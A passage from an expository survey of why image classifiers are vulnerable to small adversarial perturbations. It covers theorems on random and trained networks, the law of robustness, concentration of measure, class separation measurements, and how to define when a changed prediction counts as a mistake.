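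First, the size of the score, |f(x)|, rarely exceeds some constant a. Each unit adds up many inputs with random weights, which are scaled so that the mean square of the sum is no larger than the largest mean square in the previous layer. The activation function multiplies this by at most the square of its steepest slope. After a fixed number of layers, the mean square of the score is therefore below a constant, so the score is rarely large.

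Second, the gradient at x has length G of at least some constant C. The proof follows a fixed direction through the network and shows that each layer shortens it by at most a constant factor. At every position, at least a tenth of the units respond to that direction with a slope that isn't close to zero. This requires that the activation function's slopes at r and −r not both be tiny.

Third, the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C of x. Three quantities control the change:

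- the largest single entry of the gradient, including the gradients at intermediate layers
- the most that any convolutional layer can stretch a signal
- the change in the slopes of the activation functions between x and the nearby point.

The first quantity shrinks towards zero as the image gains positions, because the gradient spreads over more entries. Bounding the second took most of the new work. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so Daniely and Mehalel bounded the stretching at each frequency, in a space of manageable size, and then combined the bounds.

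The third quantity is the reason the proof needs an activation function with two derivatives. A small change in the input changes the slope of such a function only slightly, whereas the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover ReLU, but their theorem covers only smooth versions of it.

If the score at x is positive, the attacker takes one step of length 2a/G against the gradient. The gradient changes by at most a third of its length along the way, so the score falls by at least 4a/3. Since the score started at a or below, it ends at −a/3 or below, and its sign flips. All of this holds at once with probability at least 95%.

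The step's length doesn't depend on d, the number of entries in the image, while the image's length grows as √d if most of its entries aren't close to zero. The size of the perturbation relative to the image is therefore of order 1/√d, as in the linear case. A theorem this general couldn't guarantee a much smaller perturbation, because a random linear function already needs one of that order.

The 1.8% figure for 3,072 numbers gives only the scale, since the theorem multiplies it by a constant. The proof's constants are very loose. Even with one convolutional layer and the most favourable activation function, they allow a step of length about 14,700, while an image with 3,072 entries between −1 and 1 has length at most about 55. The proof also needs many more input channels than the three in a colour photograph. It shows how the distance shrinks as the number of input entries grows, but gives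 no usable guarantee for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Do trained networks behave the same way?

Training changes the weights, so trained networks may lack a property that random networks have. In a small experiment on MNIST, Daniely and Schacham scaled each digit to a length of 28, the square root of its 784 pixels, and trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of 1,000 sampled digits, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long.

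In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that training itself can make a network vulnerable to small perturbations. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training inputs all have length √d, where d is the input dimension, and point in nearly perpendicular directions.

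For such data, a robust network can give each training example its own hidden unit, with a threshold high enough that no other example activates it. A small perturbation then affects only one unit, and changing the network's output label takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of √d.

Gradient flow doesn't find this network. Earlier work had shown that once the network labels all the training data correctly, gradient flow moves it towards solutions that favour large margins relative to the size of the weights. (More precisely, these solutions satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.) For a linear classifier, this would also maximise the distance from the training examples to the boundary, but with a hidden layer, it can leave the boundary close to them.

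Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training examples, one along each coordinate axis, half in each class. In the robust network, a threshold stops each unit from responding to any example but its own, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes a label. Removing the thresholds and halving the weights that multiply the inputs gives the same scores on all the training examples, so smaller weights achieve the same margins. But each unit is now exactly at its switching point for the other units' examples. A perturbation can slightly activate all the units of the opposite class at once, and together they outweigh the correct unit. This takes a perturbation of length 2√2, or about 2.8, however large d is. With d = 3,072, the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 27.7.

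The general theorem covers every network that satisfies those first-order conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. If there are m training examples, with a fixed share in each class, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) changes the label of every example. The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's. It depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works on any network this kind of training could reach. This may help explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled another.

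The theorem applies only to a limited number of training examples, about √d if they are random. The experiments used far more, up to d^1.5 examples in up to 1,000 dimensions. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the label of every example at or near the smallest margin, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the experiments used random points with random labels, and both they and the theorem concern training examples rather than new ones.

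In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse gradient descent with finite steps on more structured data. Each of two classes consists of several clusters, as "animal" might contain cats, dogs and frogs. The k cluster centres have length √d and are at right angles to each other, and each input is a centre plus random noise. A network with one hidden layer could use a separate hidden unit for each cluster. They prove that gradient descent from small starting weights instead makes each unit learn an average of all the cluster centres in its class.

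Suppose a network scores an input by comparing it with the sum of each class's cluster centres. At a centre, only that centre's term contributes, so the score is d. An attacker can use all k centres at once, and the relevant gradient has length √(kd), so the boundary is d/√(kd) = √(d/k) away. With d = 3,072 and k = 100, that distance is 5.5, whereas a boundary halfway between centres of opposite classes, which are 78 apart, would be 39 away.

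Training with finer labels corrects the fault. When Li and colleagues train the same kind of network to predict which cluster an input belongs to, and then merge those predictions into two classes, the network learns each cluster separately and its robustness is of order √d, the best possible. They also report that finer labels improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even without adversarial training.

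In both theorems, a robust classifier exists for the same data, so the small perturbations are caused by the network, or by the training that selected it over a robust one, and not by the data. Daniely and Schacham's theorem about random networks similarly holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier has no adversarial examples. They consider these the most interesting cases, because adversarial examples puzzle us only when people can do the task without being fooled.

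To apply this reasoning to photographs, we need evidence that a robust classifier exists for them too. Petersen and Zech construct one for any finite training set of distinct images, but nobody has proved that one exists for new photographs. The main evidence that one does is human vision, which counts only for perturbations that don't change people's answers.

### Network size and the law of robustness

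A network may also be fragile because it has too few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples of d numbers each. Fitting the examples takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. In general, the network's Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its output can change with the input, is at least of order √(nd/p).

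The law has three main conditions. The weights can't be extremely large. The labels must contain some noise, and the network must fit them more closely than a perfect predictor could given that noise. The inputs must come from a distribution with isoperimetry, which here means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of distributions that have it.

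The core of the proof is a counting argument. The labels are randomly +1 or −1. For any fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry implies that for at least one of the two labels, a random input has a probability of only about exp(−d/L²) of giving a value near that label. To fit all n examples, the function must reach both values many times, which happens with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to fit the data only if p is at least about nd/L².

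CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so n × d is about 154 million. Ignoring constants and assuming the conditions hold with all 3,072 dimensions, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters and at least 5.5 for one with five million. The lower bound falls to 1 only at about 154 million parameters.

Real images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would reduce the number of parameters required. On this basis, Bubeck and Sellke use the law to estimate that MNIST requires one to ten million parameters and ImageNet 10 to 100 billion, though they call these estimates highly speculative. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, robustly trained networks had at most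 about one billion parameters at the time of the estimate.

Later work has tested how far the law depends on its conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower limit of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant for any bounded distribution of inputs. Without the factor d, this places little restriction on a network with more parameters than examples. The paper also proves that any function that fits the noisy data, however many parameters it has, has a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d) or more. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this limit matters only for enormous datasets or very low dimensions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a further extension by Das and colleagues from squared error to a broad family of losses, including the common ones for classification.

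A large Lipschitz constant means that the output changes quickly somewhere, but not necessarily near any image that matters. The law also gives a network size that is necessary, but not sufficient, for a small Lipschitz constant. Vardi and colleagues' theorem holds at any width, so adding units doesn't by itself make training produce a robust network. The law applies only to networks that fit noise in the labels, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before then could avoid the need for a larger network.

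### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

A trained network can be accurate, withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny adversarial perturbation. Most of the random noise cancels, as in the coin-toss perturbation of a linear classifier. If the boundary near an image is flat, noise of length s typically moves the image only s/55 towards or away from the boundary.

| Length of the random noise | Chance of crossing the boundary |
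|---|---|
| r | practically zero |
| 10r | less than one in 50 million |
| 20r | about 0.3% |
| 55r | about 16% |

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton and colleagues (2023) show that this combination arises with high probability in a simple model of high-dimensional data. They also observe it in networks trained on standard image datasets, where even large random noise did not reveal the weakness. Real boundaries are curved, so the chances will differ from those in the table.

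Sampling is therefore a poor way to look for adversarial examples. If the boundary is flat, a tester who adds noise of length 10r to a million copies of the image has about a 98% chance of seeing no errors, even though a perturbation a tenth as long would change the label.

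## Can the data make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier?

Some kinds of data make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. If the inputs spread widely enough over a high-dimensional space, almost all of them lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. The only exceptions are inputs whose label covers more than half of the space. Several groups proved versions of this in 2018, all using the same fact about high-dimensional geometry. Photographs don't seem to spread out in the way the theorems require, based on the evidence so far, but the question is still open.

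### Concentration of measure

Suppose someone paints the northern half of an ordinary ball of radius 1. About 52.5% of the surface is painted or within 0.05 of the paint. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the figure is at least 98.7%.

The difference comes from the number of coordinates. For any point on the sphere, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so with 3,072 of them a typical coordinate is only about 1/√3072, or 0.018. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly every point is close to the equator, and therefore to the painted half.

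The paint doesn't have to cover a hemisphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, any region that covers half the sphere has at least as much of the sphere within a given distance of it as a hemisphere does. So in high dimensions, if a region covers half the sphere, almost every point on the sphere lies near it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

The same thing happens in the space of images. In a CIFAR-sized image of pure static, each of the 3,072 values is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Two such images are typically 22.6 apart in L2 distance. But however we divide the space of images into two equal halves, at least 99.3% of static images are within an L2 distance of 1 of whichever half we pick.

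A classifier also divides the space. If the label "cat" covers at most half of it, the other labels cover at least half, so almost every point is close to one that the classifier doesn't label "cat". Daniely's proof about random convolutional networks applied the same kind of geometry to rotations of a single input. The theorems below apply it to the data, so they need no assumptions about the network.

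### Theorems about changed labels

Shafahi and colleagues consider images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which form the unit cube. Each class has a probability density over the cube, and U is the maximum of that density. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and large for a class concentrated in a small region. Their theorem applies to any class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half the cube. It uses the corrupted-instance definition, which counts an image as vulnerable if the classifier already mislabels it or gives some image within an L2 distance of ε a label other than the original's class.

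The proof has three steps. The other labels cover at least half the cube. By concentration of measure, the images further than ε from all of those labels fill a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The class can place at most U times that volume of its probability there, so the share of vulnerable images is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a slip and that the proof gives π.)

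With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is about 99.3%. But a class with U = 1 fills the whole cube while its label covers only half, so the classifier already mislabels at least half the images. A class spread evenly over exactly half the cube has U = 2. A classifier can label all of it correctly, and the bound at ε = 1 is still 98.6%. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.5, the bound is 71%.

The guarantee disappears quickly as U grows. At ε = 1, the bound guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 145. If a class uses only half the range of eight of the 3,072 values, U is already 2⁸ = 256. If it uses only half the range of every value, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. By comparison, a perturbation of length 27.7 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

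The theorem is also weak for L∞ budgets. At 8/255 it guarantees nothing, even with U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that some ways of dividing the cube come close to the bound, so the weakness isn't just due to a loose proof. For example, if a classifier checks whether a single colour value is above 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its answer on only about 6% of images of random static.

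*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator produces the images, instead of limiting their density. The generator turns d random numbers from a normal distribution into an image, as many image-generating networks do. Smooth means that moving the random numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t. Concentration of measure holds for the random numbers, and the generator's smoothness carries it over to the images. If the classifier gives no label to more than half the images, the share whose predicted label changes within a distance of η is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)). At η = 2L, this lower bound is 83%.

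That distance is small relative to a typical image when d is large and L isn't. If images are scaled to have the same average length as the lists of random numbers that generate them, a typical image has a length of about √d, while 2L need not grow with d. The theorem uses the prediction-change definition. It holds even if the attacker can use only images that the generator could produce, so the perturbed image can be as natural as the original.

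To calculate their bound, the three researchers trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. The bound implies that changes of at most 10% of the typical image length can alter any classifier's label on at least a quarter of the images. Real networks were far more fragile, with a quarter of the images changing label within 0.02% of that length for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Geometry of this kind could therefore account for only a small part of the fragility they measured.

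Fawzi and colleagues also proved that accurate classifiers share some of these perturbations. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, the guarantee for a single perturbation that changes both predictions is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for one classifier. This may be another reason why an image altered to fool one network often fools another.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, count every possible n × n image equally, without assuming which are likely, and measure a perturbation by how many pixels it changes. For any label that covers at most half of these images, at most a share 2·exp(−2c²) of the images with that label keep it under every change to cn + 2 pixels. With c = 1.5, that share is 2.2%, and the attacker may change 50 of the 1,024 pixels (4.9%) in a 32 × 32 image, or 338 of the 50,176 pixels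 (0.7%) in a 224 × 224 image. The fraction of pixels needed therefore shrinks as images get larger.

They also show that no general theorem could do much better. A classifier that adds up all the colour values and compares the total with the midpoint is as robust as their bound allows, up to a constant factor. But the bound counts all images equally, and almost all of them look like static. Photographs are such a tiny share that every one of them could be among the exceptions.

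### Theorems about mistakes

The theorems so far guarantee that a label changes, whether or not the change is an error. Two other results from 2018 use the error-region definition, which counts only real mistakes, and show that errors can still be close to an input when the error rate is low.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task in which the right answer is always known. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere the point is on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million. But an attack that moved points only along their own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest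 two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

"Adversarial Spheres" proves that this average distance is close to the largest that geometry allows. For a given error rate, the errors on the inner sphere are furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. In high dimensions, even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. The largest possible average distance to an error is about z/√n, where n is the dimension and the error rate equals the probability that a normal variable is more than z standard deviations above its mean. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23.

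A classifier can escape this limit only by making no errors at all, which is possible for this task. A simpler network that adds up weighted squares of the inputs learned a perfect rule from unlimited training data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its 500 weights were outside the range that a perfect rule requires, and it had adversarial examples.

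*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any space with concentration of measure. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half the inputs. Suppose the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b). Then more than half the inputs must lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs further than b from every error would form a set containing at least half the inputs, and the errors, whose share is greater than α(b), would all lie further than b from that set, which contradicts the definition of α(b). Since the inputs within b of an error make up more than half the total, all but a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₂ of one of them, and so within b + b₂ of an error.

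Suppose each input has 3,072 independent entries, and we measure a perturbation by how many entries it changes. An inequality for such inputs implies that if a classifier has an error rate of 1%, an attacker who can change any 169 entries (5.5%) of each input can make it wrong on at least 99% of inputs. For the same error rates, the number of changes sufficient for this grows only as the square root of the total number of entries.

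These results prove that a perturbation exists, but not that an attacker can find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find one in polynomial time when the inputs have independent entries and the error rate isn't negligible.

| Result | Inputs | Definition | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | cube or sphere, with a limit on each class's density | corrupted instance | yes |
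| Fawzi and colleagues | images from a smooth generator | prediction change | yes |
| Dai and Gifford | all possible images, counted equally | prediction change | yes |
| Gilmer and colleagues | two concentric spheres | error region | no |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any space with concentration of measure | error region | no |

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

In real photographs, unlike in static, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and pictures of cats fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. If each class occupies a small region far from the others, a robust classifier should be possible.

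Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned this objection into two theorems. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. A class is localised if nearly all of its probability, at least 1 − δ, falls in a region with a volume of at most C·exp(−nε), where C is a constant. (They use the word "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised" because concentration of measure is a different property.)

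The first theorem shows that at least one class must be localised if some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under every perturbation of length ε. The inputs that this classifier still classifies correctly after any such perturbation lie more than ε from the boundary of the region with their label. They have to fit into a tiny fraction of that region's volume, because in high dimensions hardly any of it is that far from the boundary. For example, removing a layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume.

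Localisation isn't enough to guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same small region. The second theorem therefore also requires separation, meaning that each class has its own region and at most a share γ of any class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Some classifier then has an error rate of at most δ + γ under perturbations of length ε. It assigns each class's label to all points within ε of that class's region, with some care where these areas overlap.

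Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere of radius 1. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The unlimited density makes U infinite for the first class, so Shafahi's bound gives no guarantee. A flat boundary between the classes works well, since an attacker who can move points by 0.01 can change the label of only about a tenth of the first class and practically none of the second.

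This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which apply to data that is spread out more evenly. It also doesn't give a method for finding the robust classifier, which could be too hard to compute.

Shafahi and colleagues had made a similar point about their own bound. They enlarged the MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of b × b identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but they proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every classifier grows only b times longer, as do the images themselves. The higher density of the enlarged classes exactly offsets the extra dimensions. But ordinary training produced networks that were much easier to fool on the larger digits. Since the limit for the best classifier hadn't changed relative to the images' length, the extra fragility came from the training. Networks with adversarial training followed the predicted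 scaling.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images. The two have almost the same number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072, and both tasks have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U.

Gilmer and colleagues checked their result against MNIST. They constructed a set containing 1% of the digits, and the average distance from the other digits to this set was 6.59. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. Any theorem that uses only the error rate must also hold for a set like theirs, so it can't explain why the network's errors were so close.

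### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurements of separation in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each of four datasets, they found the smallest L∞ distance between two training images of different classes, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of a different class. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

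| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The relevant quantity is half the distance, as in Petersen and Zech's theorem about training images, and it exceeds the usual perturbation budget in every dataset. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had a handful of similar exceptions.

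Yang and colleagues also proved that if every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation shorter than r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the closest. A perturbation shorter than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier still picks the right class. Its scores also change by at most 1/r per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on these datasets, and that the training methods cause the loss of accuracy.

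That goes further than the measurements alone can support. The theorem depends on the distances between all possible cat and dog images, while the table covers only the collected ones. Samples in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. If 50,000 CIFAR-sized images of random static were each labeled by a coin toss, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in L∞, a wider gap than any in the table. Yet no classifier could predict the labels of new static images, and Shafahi's theorem is strongest for static.

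Yang and colleagues accept that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on new images. They argue that if near-identical images from different classes exist, they must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. The measurements show that perturbations of the usual sizes don't make errors unavoidable on these images. Whether a classifier could learn to be robust on new ones depends on how each class is distributed between its sampled images.

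### The 2026 resolution study

The 2023 survey *It Is All About Data* describes several attempts to measure concentration in real datasets and so estimate the best robustness any classifier could reach. Most used small images at one resolution. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested what happens as the resolution of the same images increases.

They used three datasets:

- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
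- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated images, where the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one.

They shrank the originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, so the inputs ranged from 12,288 to 480,000 numbers.

To measure localisation, they drew a box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which that class varies. They report λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of dimensions, so exp(−λ) is the geometric mean of the side lengths. The box has zero volume unless the class has more images than dimensions, so they used resolutions of 32 to 96 pixels and created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and making other changes to the originals.

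The average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05, in a space where each value can range from 0 to 1. The method may explain some of this, because each VegSeed class had only 300 original photographs, and altered copies of them can't cover everything a class contains. But with λ = 0.80, Shafahi's bound gives no guarantee until the typical change per value reaches about 0.5, enough to turn an image grey. The attacks in the study typically needed changes of 0.001 to 0.01, roughly 50 to 500 times smaller.

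So these images violate the theorems' assumptions, and violate them more as the resolution rises. If localisation alone determined robustness, robustness should have become easier to achieve at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by training 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and three datasets. They then used a version of projected gradient descent to search for the smallest perturbation that made each network misclassify each image.

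The table shows results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. Mean squared error is the average squared change to the individual values, given here for a 90% success rate. The L2 lengths are calculated from it.

| Dataset | Mean squared error, 64 pixels | Mean squared error, 400 pixels | Fall | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.000043 | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
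| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.000057 | 6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.000003 | 23 times | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The attacks became easier in the sense that each value had to change less. The total length of the perturbation grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, while the length of the images grew by a factor of about 6.25. If the perturbation's length had stayed constant, as the theorems predict for classes with a fixed U, the mean squared error would have fallen by a factor of 39. The trend is in the direction that concentration of measure predicts, although the theorems don't apply to these data.

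Forcing a particular wrong label required a mean squared error 2.2 to 3.9 times as high as causing any misclassification, averaged over the possible target labels, so the perturbation was less than twice as long. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended Shafahi's argument to attacks with a chosen target label. If every label covers at least a tenth of the cube, choosing the target adds at most about 0.86 to the L2 distance in the bound, whatever the dimension.

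The study doesn't settle whether the trend comes from the geometry, from the way real images fill their small regions, or from the networks. The proofs about random networks also predict that the relative size of the perturbation shrinks with dimension, whatever the data. Localisation is only a necessary condition for robustness, and nobody has a practical way to check the separation that Pal's second theorem requires. These results therefore don't show that a robust classifier exists for the seeds or the dishes, though they do rule out Shafahi's bound as the explanation for the networks' failure.

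### What "any classifier" implies about fault

A theorem about any classifier also covers people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone at a monitor who labels each image or leaves it unlabelled, while a computer repeats the earlier answer for any image that comes up again. Together they form a classifier, so the bound applies. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled images make up less than half of the total, and a small change can turn most of them into unlabelled images. Dai and Gifford's example of a small change is a line drawing of a parachute, which alters few pixels but which anyone can see on top of a photograph or static. The change in the person's answer isn't a mistake, because the picture now shows something else.

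When a theorem by Shafahi, Fawzi, or Dai and Gifford guarantees that a network's label will change, it guarantees the same for a classifier that is always right. So the guarantee alone can't show that the network is at fault.

If a theorem shows that the data make errors unavoidable for any classifier, it must apply to people too. So if people keep giving the right answer under perturbations of a size the theorem rules out, its assumptions must be false for those images. Pal and colleagues reason this way when they suggest that natural images are localised. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can describe natural images.

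The results of Gilmer and Mahloujifar differ because the failures they guarantee are real mistakes. But they start from a given error rate and show only how close those errors must be to other inputs. The spheres show how much the definition of an adversarial example matters. A perfect classifier can put its boundary at a radius of 1.15, halfway between the spheres, so an attacker can change its label by moving a point 0.15 off the inner sphere. The ReLU network's errors were slightly further away, at 0.18, but they were on the inner sphere itself, where the correct label hadn't changed.

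## When is a changed prediction a mistake?

A network makes a mistake on a perturbed image when its prediction is wrong for the image after the perturbation. In the spheres task, anyone can check this by measuring a point's distance from the centre. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a photograph shows a cat, so researchers have to choose another way to determine the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) assumes a judge who can give any input its true label or declare it unlabelable. Its experiments use a panel of people as the judge. Other researchers use the probability distribution that the data come from, and the two methods can give different results for the same image.

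### Six possible outcomes

Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 from MNIST that turns into a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. Suppose a network labels the original 3 correctly, and someone then perturbs the image.

| What the judge now sees | Prediction | Verdict | Result in a standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | correct | pass |
| 3 | any other digit | mistake: too sensitive | fail |
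| 5 | 5 | correct | fail |
| 5 | 3 | mistake: too insensitive, or over-robust | pass |
| 5 | a third digit, such as 8 | mistake | fail |
| no clear digit | anything | no verdict | pass only if the prediction is 3 |

A standard test scores the network against the image's original label. If the image has been changed from a 3 to a 5, the test therefore counts 5 as a mistake and 3 as correct.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes excessive sensitivity and excessive insensitivity as complementary failures. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) sorts perturbed images by whether the judge still gives them their original label, rather than by how the network responds to them. For a given perturbation budget, the sorting is therefore the same whichever network is tested.

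The label-changing distance ε*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the judge give x a different class. "Unlabelable" doesn't count as a different class, so a perturbation can make the image unlabelable even when the budget is below ε*(x). If it does, a changed prediction isn't a mistake.

In L∞, ε*(x) can't be much larger than 0.5, a budget large enough to turn any image grey. With a slightly larger budget, an attacker can also draw a faint picture of something else on the grey, so ε*(x) exceeds 0.5 by at most the faintest contrast at which people can recognise the new object.

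Tramèr and colleagues limit the perturbation size for over-robust mistakes too. Without a limit, an attacker who starts from an 8 could replace it with an unaltered image of a different digit that the network already misreads as an 8.

### Why one budget cannot separate the cases

Ideally, a budget would include every perturbation that keeps the true label and exclude every perturbation that changes it. That would require the norm to rank images by similarity the way people do, and the usual norms don't.

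Changing 20 pixels of the handwritten 3 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of at most √20, or about 4.5. Lightening 600 black background pixels by 0.2 each, without changing the digit, gives a longer perturbation of 0.2 × √600, or about 4.9, but the image still plainly shows a 3.

The same thing happens with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation of L2 length 19, although random noise of the same length is imperceptible. Any dataset with small objects will have this problem, because a short perturbation is enough to cover a small object.

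L∞ fails in a different way. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, the largest possible, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading the digit. Hand-made changes of at most 0.4 per pixel, which are smaller under L∞, led people to read most of the altered digits differently.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the judge if, for every image x, all images with the same true label as x are closer to x than any image with a different label. If this fails for some x, the distance is misaligned, and some image with x's label is at least as far from x as the nearest image with a different label, which is ε*(x) away. A network can then pass a test with a budget below ε*(x) and still misclassify the more distant image that has x's label. With a budget above ε*(x), a network can pass only by making a mistake, because it must give x's label to an image with a different true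 label.

A better distance would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Suppose we had such a distance for handwritten digits. We could choose one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the example with the correct label is closer than the other nine, so this nearest-neighbour rule never makes an error. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

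The lemma applies only to perfect alignment, which would require every 3, in any handwriting, to be closer to the original 3 than any 5 is. A distance that falls short of this could still match human judgement much better than L2 does, or it could be reliable only for small changes to ordinary photographs.

### Letting the radius vary

Another approach keeps the norm but lets the required radius vary by input. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) propose that a classifier should keep its label around x only as far as the Bayes classifier does. The Bayes classifier is the best possible classifier, which gives each input its most probable label under the data distribution.

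A small example shows what can go wrong with a fixed radius. Half the data are at one point and are always cats, and the other half are at a second point one unit away and are always dogs. An input fails the test if the classifier gives a wrong label anywhere less than a radius r away from it. The robust error is the share of inputs that fail.

| Radius r | Lowest robust error if both points have correct labels | Robust error if every input gets the label "cat" |
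|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.01 | 100% | 50% |

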